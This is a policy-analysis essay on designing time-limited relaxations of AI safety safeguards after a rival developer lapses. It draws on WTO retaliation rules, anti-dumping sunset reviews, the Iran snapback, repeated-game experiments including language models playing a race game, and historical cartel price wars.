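| Measure | What ends it | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation under WTO rules | The offender complies or the parties settle | No limit |
| Emergency limits on imports | A date | Eight years |
| US anti-dumping orders | A review every five years, unless two agencies favour continuation | No limit |

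The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets a member that has won a dispute suspend trade concessions to the loser, for instance by raising tariffs, if the loser doesn't comply in time. Under Article 22.8 of the WTO's dispute-settlement rules, the suspension is temporary and may last only until the loser removes the offending measure, makes good the harm in another way or settles with the winner. This is the second rule, return after compliance, and the article sets no end date for the suspension.

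The rules do address the winner's motive to find fault. Article 23 forbids members from deciding on their own that another member has broken an agreement. If the two sides disagree about whether the loser has complied, a panel (the original one if possible) must report within 90 days. A and B would need a similar body to decide whether B's restored filters were comparable to the old ones.

The WTO system is weaker as a deterrent. The panel stage should take no more than nine months, or twelve with an appeal, and the loser should then have no more than 15 months to comply. An offender could therefore keep its measure for two years or more before facing retaliation. With the payoffs of the running example and a yearly δ of 0.9, a lapse that went unanswered for 24 months would require 31 months of relaxation. Under WTO rules, an offender that complies at the last moment faces no retaliation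 and keeps what it has gained, as B does if A restores its safeguards at the same time as B. The rules also limit retaliation to the level of the harm and rank full compliance above any retaliation, so they serve mainly to end violations rather than to punish past ones.

The WTO sets time limits on safeguard measures, which are emergency import limits that protect an industry from a surge of imports. According to METI, Japan's trade ministry, a country may keep such a limit for four years at first and eight at most. The country must also loosen the limit gradually, as the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* explains, so the protected industry faces some competition before the limit ends. When a country is allowed to depart from the usual way of dividing a quota because imports from certain members have grown disproportionately, the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade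 Organization* rules out any extension beyond the initial period. A developer could likewise allow extensions for minor relaxations but not for the most dangerous ones.

American anti-dumping orders, which add a duty to imports that foreign firms sell below their normal value, come closest to the third rule. According to *Sunset Reviews*, from the US International Trade Commission (USITC), the law requires the government to revoke an order after five years unless a review justifies keeping it. *Trade Remedies*, from the federal auditors at GAO, explains that an order stays only if the Commerce Department finds that dumping would be likely to continue or recur without the order, and the USITC finds that injury to American producers would be likely to continue or recur. The same reviews cover duties against foreign subsidies.

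The legal default thus favours an end, but many orders survive. Of 705 orders that the agencies reviewed in fiscal years 1998 to 2008, 53.2 per cent stayed in force, according to USITC's *Import Injury Investigations Case Statistics* (2010). A separate count up to August 2009, in USITC's *Five-Year ("Sunset") Review Status* (2009), gives the outcomes by type of review:

| How the review went | Orders | Orders kept |
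|---|---|---|
| No American party responded to the first notice | 130 | None |
| The Commission decided after a shortened review | 122 | 117 (96%) |
| The Commission decided after a full review | 420 | 279 (66%) |

A duty ended automatically if the companies that benefited from it stayed silent, but when somebody responded and the Commission reached a decision, it kept almost three out of four orders. Some of this difference is expected, because producers are more likely to defend an order that still protects them from real dumping. But a benefit that lasts five years also creates a group with a reason to seek another five-year extension.

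Some orders have lasted for decades. In September 2001, the United States imposed duties on steel reinforcing bars from eight countries. It revoked the duties on South Korean bars in 2007, but those on the other seven countries came up for another five-year review in November 2023 (Commerce Department, 2024). USITC's *Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* gives "low levels of terminated orders" as one reason for the agency's growing workload.

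This is probably partly because the agencies have to ask whether dumping and injury would be likely if the order ended, which is a prediction about conduct that the order itself discourages. A body that had to decide whether B would be likely to lapse again once A restored its safeguards could almost always point to the first lapse and answer yes. That would be harder to justify if the body had to decide whether B's safeguards are back today. The body should also not be made up of A's own managers, who would be in the same position as the protected steel producers.

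### The sanctions that returned

The United Nations has shown that a default can bring back restrictions despite determined opposition. In 2015, Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed a deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme and provided for an end to earlier sanctions. Under its "snapback" clause, those sanctions would return if Iran seriously broke the deal. In the comparison with A and B, the sanctions correspond to safeguards and sanctions relief to relaxation.

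Under the procedure described by Security Council Report (2025), a party to the deal first takes its complaint to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to resolve it. If that fails, the party may notify the Council, which then has 30 days to vote on whether to continue the relief. If no member has submitted a draft resolution to continue it within ten days, the Council's president must do so. The old sanctions return unless the Council adopts the draft. A permanent member can therefore veto the continuation of relief but not the return of the sanctions. According to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, this arrangement was deliberate.

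France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. Russia and China proposed a six-month delay to leave time for diplomacy, but the Council rejected it on 26 September, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* reports that the earlier resolutions came back into force on 28 September. As permanent members, Russia and China could each have vetoed the sanctions if reimposing them had required an ordinary Council vote.

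An earlier attempt to use the snapback showed that the clause left room for dispute over who could trigger it. The United States announced in May 2018 that it would no longer give Iran the promised relief from American sanctions, but in August 2020 it tried to start the snapback (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition*, 2026). In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that the resolution named it as a participant and that leaving the deal had not changed this. The Arms Control Association describes the trigger as belonging to states still party to the deal. A and B could have the same dispute if A dropped its own commitment and later demanded that B honour the return date.

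Snapback also needs a party to start it. If none had complained, the sanctions relief would have continued. A developer's clause can avoid this weakness by counting its time limit from the day the relaxation begins, but it can't guarantee that the developer will then restore the safeguards. The Security Council can restore a legal duty, but governments still have to enforce the sanctions, and A would likewise have to switch its filters back on.

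### What to fix before a lapse

A reinstatement clause has to settle these points while neither developer knows which of them will want to use it. After B has lapsed, each side will favour whichever reading suits it. For a lapse in biology, A might commit itself to terms like these:

| Point to settle | Example |
|---|---|
| Start | The day A publishes its finding that B has lapsed |
| Length | Two months |
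| Safeguards covered | Filters on biology questions and the matching tests before release |
| Who may extend | Four out of five outside experts, by two months at a time and no more than three times |
| Evidence for an extension | B's model still fails a safety test that it passed before the lapse |
| Another lapse during the phase | The clock keeps running, but if B is still relaxed on the return date, a new phase begins |

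If the time limit started running when A first used the relaxation, A could announce a two-month relaxation and save it for its next big release. Starting the time limit when the finding is published prevents this. The table also limits the relaxation to eight months. Anthropic's delay of pretraining had a minimum length and no maximum, which suits a period of restraint, but a relaxation needs a maximum and no minimum.

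The list of safeguards to be reinstated has to cover products as well as procedures, so that every model on sale meets the old standard on the return date. The developer can limit its dependence on the relaxed standard by telling customers the return date at the start and selling unfiltered access only under contracts that end by then. The clause allowing the relaxation should also exclude irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights.

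A second lapse during the phase is harder to handle. In the running example, B can do nothing worse than stay relaxed, which A already expects, so A has nothing further to respond to. A real rival, however, might release a second, more dangerous model. Restarting the clock, as under penance, would discourage this, but it would also let a false alarm prolong the phase. The example therefore lets the clock run and checks B's safeguards on the return date.

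The clause also needs an exit for A in case B lapses after every return. At a δ of 0.9, A loses about 1 from a failed attempt and gains 20 from a successful one, so it should not give up after the first failure. It could promise three attempts. If all three failed, A would switch from the first rule to the second and keep its safeguards relaxed until the outside experts found that B had restored its own.

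A could still delete the clause when the return date approaches. But unlike OpenAI's open-ended clause, a published date would let B, customers and regulators see when A had broken its word.

### Whether rivals may agree the terms together

A return date works best if both developers accept the same one. In the United States, such an agreement raises an antitrust question, because the Sherman Act prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

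In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* that the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down, but not to a company doing so by its own decision. The complaint draws on the companies' public statements, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

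A complaint contains only one side's argument, but if plaintiffs can build a case from public statements, two developers that published matching clauses in the same week might face one too. The relaxation would be hard to challenge on these grounds because it intensifies competition, but a shared promise to return to slower, more careful releases on a set date is easier to challenge because it restricts what both companies sell.

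Lawyers and companies disagree about how large the risk is. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could treat a coordinated slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. But those talks appeared to be about safety cooperation, not slowing development, so his view does not settle whether rivals may agree on a date for reinstating safeguards.

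There was also little official guidance. aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* noted in the summer of 2026 that the federal agencies had withdrawn their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an exemption for sharing information about serious threats, including loss of control over AI systems. The exemption could help A confirm some lapses, but it would not clearly allow A and B to agree on how long to relax their safeguards or when to restore them.

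Each developer can reduce the risk by writing its own clause without consulting the other, but the dates may then differ, and each will be less sure that the other means to return. They could instead ask the government to set common terms. GAO describes the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which protects competitors from Sherman Act liability when they jointly petition the government, unless the petition is a sham. In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to enable them. If a regulator set and enforced the return date, A would no longer have to guess whether B would restore its safeguards.

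## What experiments and cartels show

Evidence on how AI developers would respond to a rival's lapse has to come from people and firms in similar positions. Economists have paid volunteers to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and two 2026 studies use a game that resembles an AI race. Cartels show how firms responded when a member seemed to have broken an agreement.

### Which strategies people choose

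A player's moves often don't reveal which strategy it is following. If nobody ever defects, a player that would have retaliated permanently behaves exactly like one that would have forgiven at once. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, therefore elicited strategies directly, in a game where players saw each other's moves without error. Three simple strategies made up the majority of those chosen: always defecting, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The mix varied systematically with the game's parameters.

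*Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, an earlier version of the study by Dal Bó and Frechette, explains that participants designed strategies to play in their place. Designing the strategies had a negligible effect on how participants behaved, so the strategies probably reflect how they would have played anyway.

The earlier version also found that few people chose win-stay, lose-shift, under which a player repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. This is the well-known strategy closest to a fixed punishment phase. Suppose A and B both follow it and B lapses. A relaxes in the next period because it earned 0, while B stays relaxed because it earned 5. Both then earn 1, a bad result, and restore their safeguards together. The punishment phase lasts one period, which is too short to deter a lapse at any δ in the running example.

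People do choose grim trigger, which means retaliating permanently after a single defection, and they apparently find retaliation for a fixed period less natural. But permanent retaliation is a much smaller commitment in a laboratory than in an industry. If a game has a three-in-four chance of continuing after each round, only three more rounds follow on average. Participants who saw every move correctly also ran no risk of retaliating after a false alarm.

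### Leniency and forgiveness

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) added errors to the game, so that a player who meant to cooperate sometimes defected by accident. Participants used a wide variety of strategies. They cooperated substantially more when the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium, and in those conditions cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, meaning that players did not retaliate for the first defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning that players tried to return to cooperation after punishing a defection.

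A player can be slow to start punishing (lenient) and still never stop (unforgiving), for example by ignoring one defection and then retaliating permanently after the second. The result is therefore somewhat stronger evidence for waiting before responding than for keeping the response short.

Errors are very damaging to unforgiving players. Suppose each player's move goes wrong one time in eight, so that at least one of the two makes an error in about 23 per cent of rounds. If both follow grim trigger, their cooperation ends after about four rounds on average, although neither meant to defect. If both play tit-for-tat, a single error makes them take turns defecting, each copying the other's last move, until another error breaks the pattern. With the payoffs of the running example, they average 2.5 per period in the meantime instead of 3.

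Leniency can also hurt A. If A responds only when B lapses twice in a row, B can lapse every second period and average 4, while A averages 1.5. A lenient rule is safer when it requires repeated evidence about the same conduct. Suppose A's alarm has a 5 per cent chance of going off when B has kept its safeguards and an 80 per cent chance when B has lapsed. A responds only after two alarms in a row. If the errors are independent, two safe periods set off a response only once in 400 cases, while A still catches 64 per cent of lapses that last two periods. But some errors would recur. If A's testers have misunderstood B's filters, the second test will probably go wrong in the same way as the first.

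Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the replication as successful, meaning it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. That standard covers only one effect, so the result is weaker support for the detailed findings about which strategies earned most.

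### A race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each participant represented a company in a technological race against one other participant. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it forward one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Its expected length was therefore nine rounds, although the instructions wrongly gave an average of ten. The company with the most steps won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies shared it.

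Unsafe development also created a risk of a setback, but only for a company that won or tied. A setback wiped out everything the company had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner that had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

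In each round, a participant also earned the following points:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Participant is safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Participant is unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

In the notation used here, c is 1, t is 2.4, p is 2 and s is 0.6. Because p is greater than c, the game is Deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and joint relaxation punishes no one.

The final risk can reverse this. Over an expected nine rounds, two companies that are always safe earn 9 points each from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, or 59. Two that are always unsafe would earn 18 and 50, or 68, if there were no setbacks. With a maximum risk of r, they can expect 68(1 − r). Joint safety therefore pays more if

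r > 1 − 59/68,

which is about 13.2 per cent. The treatment with a maximum of 10 per cent falls just below this, so joint unsafe development was slightly better for the participants. In the other two treatments, joint safety was much better.

### What a response could achieve in this race

The prize makes a lapse much more tempting than the round payoffs suggest. If A is always safe, B needs only one unsafe round to finish half a step ahead and win all 100 points. A can respond in the next round by being unsafe once while B is safe, which brings the two level again. Or both can stay unsafe until the race ends. B's expected points, averaged over the possible lengths of the race, are:

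| Course of the race | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| B is unsafe in round 1 and A in round 2, and both are safe otherwise | 59 | 55 | 53 |
| B is unsafe from round 1 and A from round 2 | 107 | 47 | 12 |
| B is unsafe in round 5 and A in round 6, and both are safe otherwise | 69 | 64 | 61 |
| B is unsafe from round 5 and A from round 6 | 109 | 81 | 64 |

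If B lapses in the first round and the maximum risk is 60 or 90 per cent, either response leaves B worse off than joint safety would. The permanent response hurts B more, but leaves A with only about 17 points, because A stays half a step behind and never wins the prize. If A catches up and both return to safety, A earns the same as B, 55 or 53 points.

Neither response deters a lapse in the fifth round. The race may end before A can react, and B then takes the whole prize. Permanent relaxation is the weaker deterrent because B keeps its lead and wins. A one-round response takes more away from B, but it works only if B accepts penance by being safe while A catches up. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, B would rather stay unsafe and earn 81 than accept penance and earn 64. The response in such a race has to remove the lead as well as impose a loss.

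### Retaliation, falling behind and returning to safety

From the second round on, participants acted unsafely 58 per cent of the time on average. The figure was 64 per cent when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent when it was either 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60, but they were not. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task also did not predict how they behaved in the race.

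The clearest pattern was that participants tended to be unsafe after their rival had been. For a participant who had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. This estimate comes from a regression that includes each participant's first move and allows the influences to interact. An increase of this size would raise a 50 per cent chance of an unsafe choice to about 65 per cent.

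The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, emphasises race position, but the evidence for that influence is less firm. In the same regression, being one step further behind after a round in which both companies were safe would raise a 50 per cent chance of being unsafe to about 57 per cent. A rival gains only half a step from one unsafe round, which would raise the chance to about 54 per cent. The effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the regression left out the participant's first move (p = 0.113). But among participants who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, those further ahead were more likely to be unsafe again.

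Participants probably reacted mainly to the rival's last move and less to their own position in the race, but these findings are exploratory and depend on the statistical method. In the mixed-effects model that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, the rival's last move (p = 0.057) and race position (p = 0.064) both narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. An unsafe choice after a rival's unsafe move is also hard to interpret. The participant may have wanted to punish the rival, to catch up, or just to earn more, since unsafe development pays more in every round.

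Some participants switched back from unsafe to safe development, and a safe move by the rival made this more likely. A player following grim trigger would never switch back. But the regressions account for only the previous round, so they cannot show whether a typical retaliation lasted for two rounds or until the end of the race.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, sorted 341 of the human participants by their behaviour over the whole race. About 50 per cent were classed as aggressive starters who reciprocated, and 39 per cent as cautious starters. Only 5.6 per cent were "persisters", and another 5.6 per cent combined reciprocity with catching up. The groups overlap considerably, and someone playing grim trigger against a rival who stayed safe would look like a cautious player. Even so, the small share of persisters gives little support to the idea that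 most people respond to a lapse by becoming permanently unsafe.

### The responses that race models allow

The experiment developed from a series of evolutionary models, in which successful strategies spread because others imitate them. In a 2019 model, Han and colleagues included three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditional (tit-for-tat). In long races against unsafe teams, tit-for-tat did better than unconditional safety if outsiders rarely detected unsafe development, but worse if they usually detected it.

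Han and colleagues also compared penalties of different lengths. In their basic model, a team that outsiders catch being unsafe loses its benefit for that round. In a variant, it loses its benefit in every later round as well. In short races with a large prize, the lasting penalty made no difference to the results. In long races, it had the same effect as a one-round penalty with certain detection. A longer penalty can therefore make up for poor monitoring, but not when the final prize matters far more than the earnings from each round. The penalty comes from outside the race, so the result is not evidence about the harm that a long relaxation would do.

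In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, tit-for-tat did not make the race safer. The paper instead added a team that stays safe but slows an unsafe rival down. It does this in the round after each unsafe move, so the punishment stops soon after the rival becomes safe. Punishing also slows the punisher, and in an extreme version it brings both teams to a halt. With a large enough prize, this version favours safe development wherever the teams are better off if both are safe, but a race between a punisher and a persistently unsafe team never finishes.

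For their experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han added a second conditional strategy, which starts with an unsafe move and then copies the rival. When it meets the original conditional strategy, each alternates between safe and unsafe moves for the rest of the race.

| Conditional strategy | What starts the response | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Start safe, then copy | An unsafe move by the rival | A safe move by the rival |
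| Start unsafe, then copy | The strategy is unsafe from the outset | A safe move by the rival |
| Stay safe, but slow an unsafe rival | An unsafe move by the rival | A safe move by the rival |

None of these strategies is grim trigger or fixed-length punishment, so the models cannot show which of those two would do better in an AI race.

Their predictions also fit human behaviour poorly when payoffs strongly influence which strategies spread. Pham and colleagues report that, at its main reference setting, the 2026 model predicts rates of unsafe play of 99.2, 98.0 and 1.9 per cent for maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The rates among human participants were 64, 56 and 56 per cent. The model fits the data best when payoffs have only a weak influence and teams often try strategies at random.

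The predicted drop at 90 per cent occurs because only winners can suffer a setback. A team that starts safely and then copies an unsafe rival stays half a step behind, so it doesn't win the prize but also doesn't risk losing its earnings. Among real developers, a company in second place could still cause a disaster, or suffer from one that the leader caused.

### The same race with language models

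Pham and colleagues also had seven language models play the two-player race against copies of themselves, producing 60 individual histories per model. The models differed far more from one another than the human treatment groups did:

| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1 to 5 | Best predictor of later unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Race position |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
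| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| Humans | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe almost exactly as often as the human participants, but its choices depended little on what its rival had just done. An average rate of unsafe play therefore poorly predicts how a player would respond to a rival's lapse. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every decision when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when the risk was high. Given the 13 per cent threshold, this pattern would maximise the two players' joint earnings, but it doesn't prove that the model calculated this.

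For humans, the rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the information that a statistical model used to predict unsafe choices, and race position accounted for 14 per cent. This agrees with the original regressions. But the model's balanced accuracy was 54 per cent, only slightly better than chance, so most of what people did remains unexplained.

A language model can also give a valid answer without keeping track of the race. Pham and colleagues tested how well one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly in 97 per cent of cases and always gave the right payoff for a single round, but it correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison, which may have understood the game better.

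Small changes in the instructions had large effects. Telling a model that it represented an executive with the greatest appetite for risk, instead of the smallest, raised its rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafely in 16, 27 and 22 per cent of decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 per cent. A developer that used simulated races to choose the length of a punishment phase could get a different answer with each model and set of instructions. The human data are a better guide, although they come from people playing for a few pounds.

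### Price wars in three cartels

Cartel members have much more money at stake than participants in experiments, and they choose their own punishments. *A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) examines the Joint Executive Committee, a group of American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. The Committee operated openly, before the Sherman Act made such agreements illegal. Each railway set its own rates, and the Committee recorded how much each one carried. Demand varied so much that a railway that lost traffic could not be sure another had cheated.

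Porter used weekly data for 328 weeks between 1880 and 1886. According to reports from the time, the railway cartel was cooperating in about 62 per cent of those weeks. He estimated that rates were about two-thirds higher when the railways cooperated. Changes in demand and costs alone could not explain the movements in price. The main price wars, in 1881, 1884 and 1885, took up a large part of the period, but the railways went back to cooperating afterwards.

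This resembles Green and Porter's theory, in which weak demand sets off temporary price wars even though nobody has cheated. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, reexamined the same cartel and found more support for that theory than for Rotemberg and Saloner's prediction about booms. He also found some signs of secret price cuts. If the railways sometimes cheated, their punishments did not deter every lapse, and some price wars may have been responses to actual cheating.

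Levenstein (1997), in *Price Wars and the Stability of Collusion*, found that price wars in the American bromine industry before the First World War had different causes. Those that arose because firms could not observe each other well were short and mild. The more severe ones were part of a struggle over the terms of the agreement, such as how to divide the profits. Similarly, A might keep its safeguards relaxed after B had restored its own, in order to win a more favourable definition of "comparable" safeguards. A would have less room to do this if the developers had set a maximum length for the relaxation before the lapse.

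In the sugar industry, punishments were often smaller still. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, used detailed notes of meetings at the Sugar Institute, a trade association of American refiners founded in the late 1920s. The Institute standardised business practices so that refiners could notice secret discounts more easily, but it did not fix prices or output directly. At the meetings, members also discussed whether particular actions broke the rules and explained actions that others might mistake for cheating.

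When refiners cheated, the others usually responded with limited retaliation instead of a general price war. The evidence is narrative, so it does not reliably establish how often cheating met a limited response. But it shows that a cartel can survive known violations without threatening to end all cooperation after each one. Under Abreu's penal codes, by contrast, the same severe punishment can follow any offence, however small.

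These histories probably overstate how often price wars end. A cartel that followed grim trigger would collapse after its first serious alarm, and historians might record it as a failed cartel without counting a price war. The railways, the bromine producers and the sugar refiners are known for their repeated conflicts partly because their cooperation resumed. The cases therefore show that temporary punishment can work, but not that it works more often than permanent punishment would.

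### How far the comparison with developers goes

Like the members of these cartels, leading AI developers are few, know one another, expect to keep competing and have incomplete information about what their rivals are doing. In these respects, they resemble cartel members more than they resemble strangers who play an online game for twenty minutes. The railways and sugar refiners had no outside authority to enforce their agreements, and developers that make voluntary commitments are in much the same position.

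However, cartel members could respond more often than AI developers can. The railway data cover more than six years of weekly decisions, while a developer that releases a major model every four months would make only about 19 releases in that time. The length of a price war in weeks is therefore a poor guide to how long a relaxation should last.

Some parts of AI development are also harder to observe than prices and shipments. The Sugar Institute addressed this problem by making refiners' conduct easier to compare, and developers could similarly publish their results on the same safety tests. However, a shared test would not detect poor internal security. Regular meetings like the refiners' would also be legally risky for developers, especially if they discussed when to release their products.

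Price wars between cartel members differ from relaxed safeguards most in whom they harm. A price war benefits customers by lowering prices, so one that lasts too long harms mainly the firms that started it. A long relaxation of safeguards endangers the public. Cartel members had no reason to shorten their price wars for the public's sake, and the wars they found profitable may have lasted longer than would be tolerable for a relaxation of safeguards. The 2026 race experiment has the same limitation, since each participant's setback destroyed only that participant's earnings.

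A railway could also raise its rates again after a price war, with little lasting damage beyond the lost revenue. The cartel evidence is therefore most relevant to safeguards that a developer can switch off and on again, such as filters on a model it runs itself. The railways' repeated returns to cooperation offer little reassurance about irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights.
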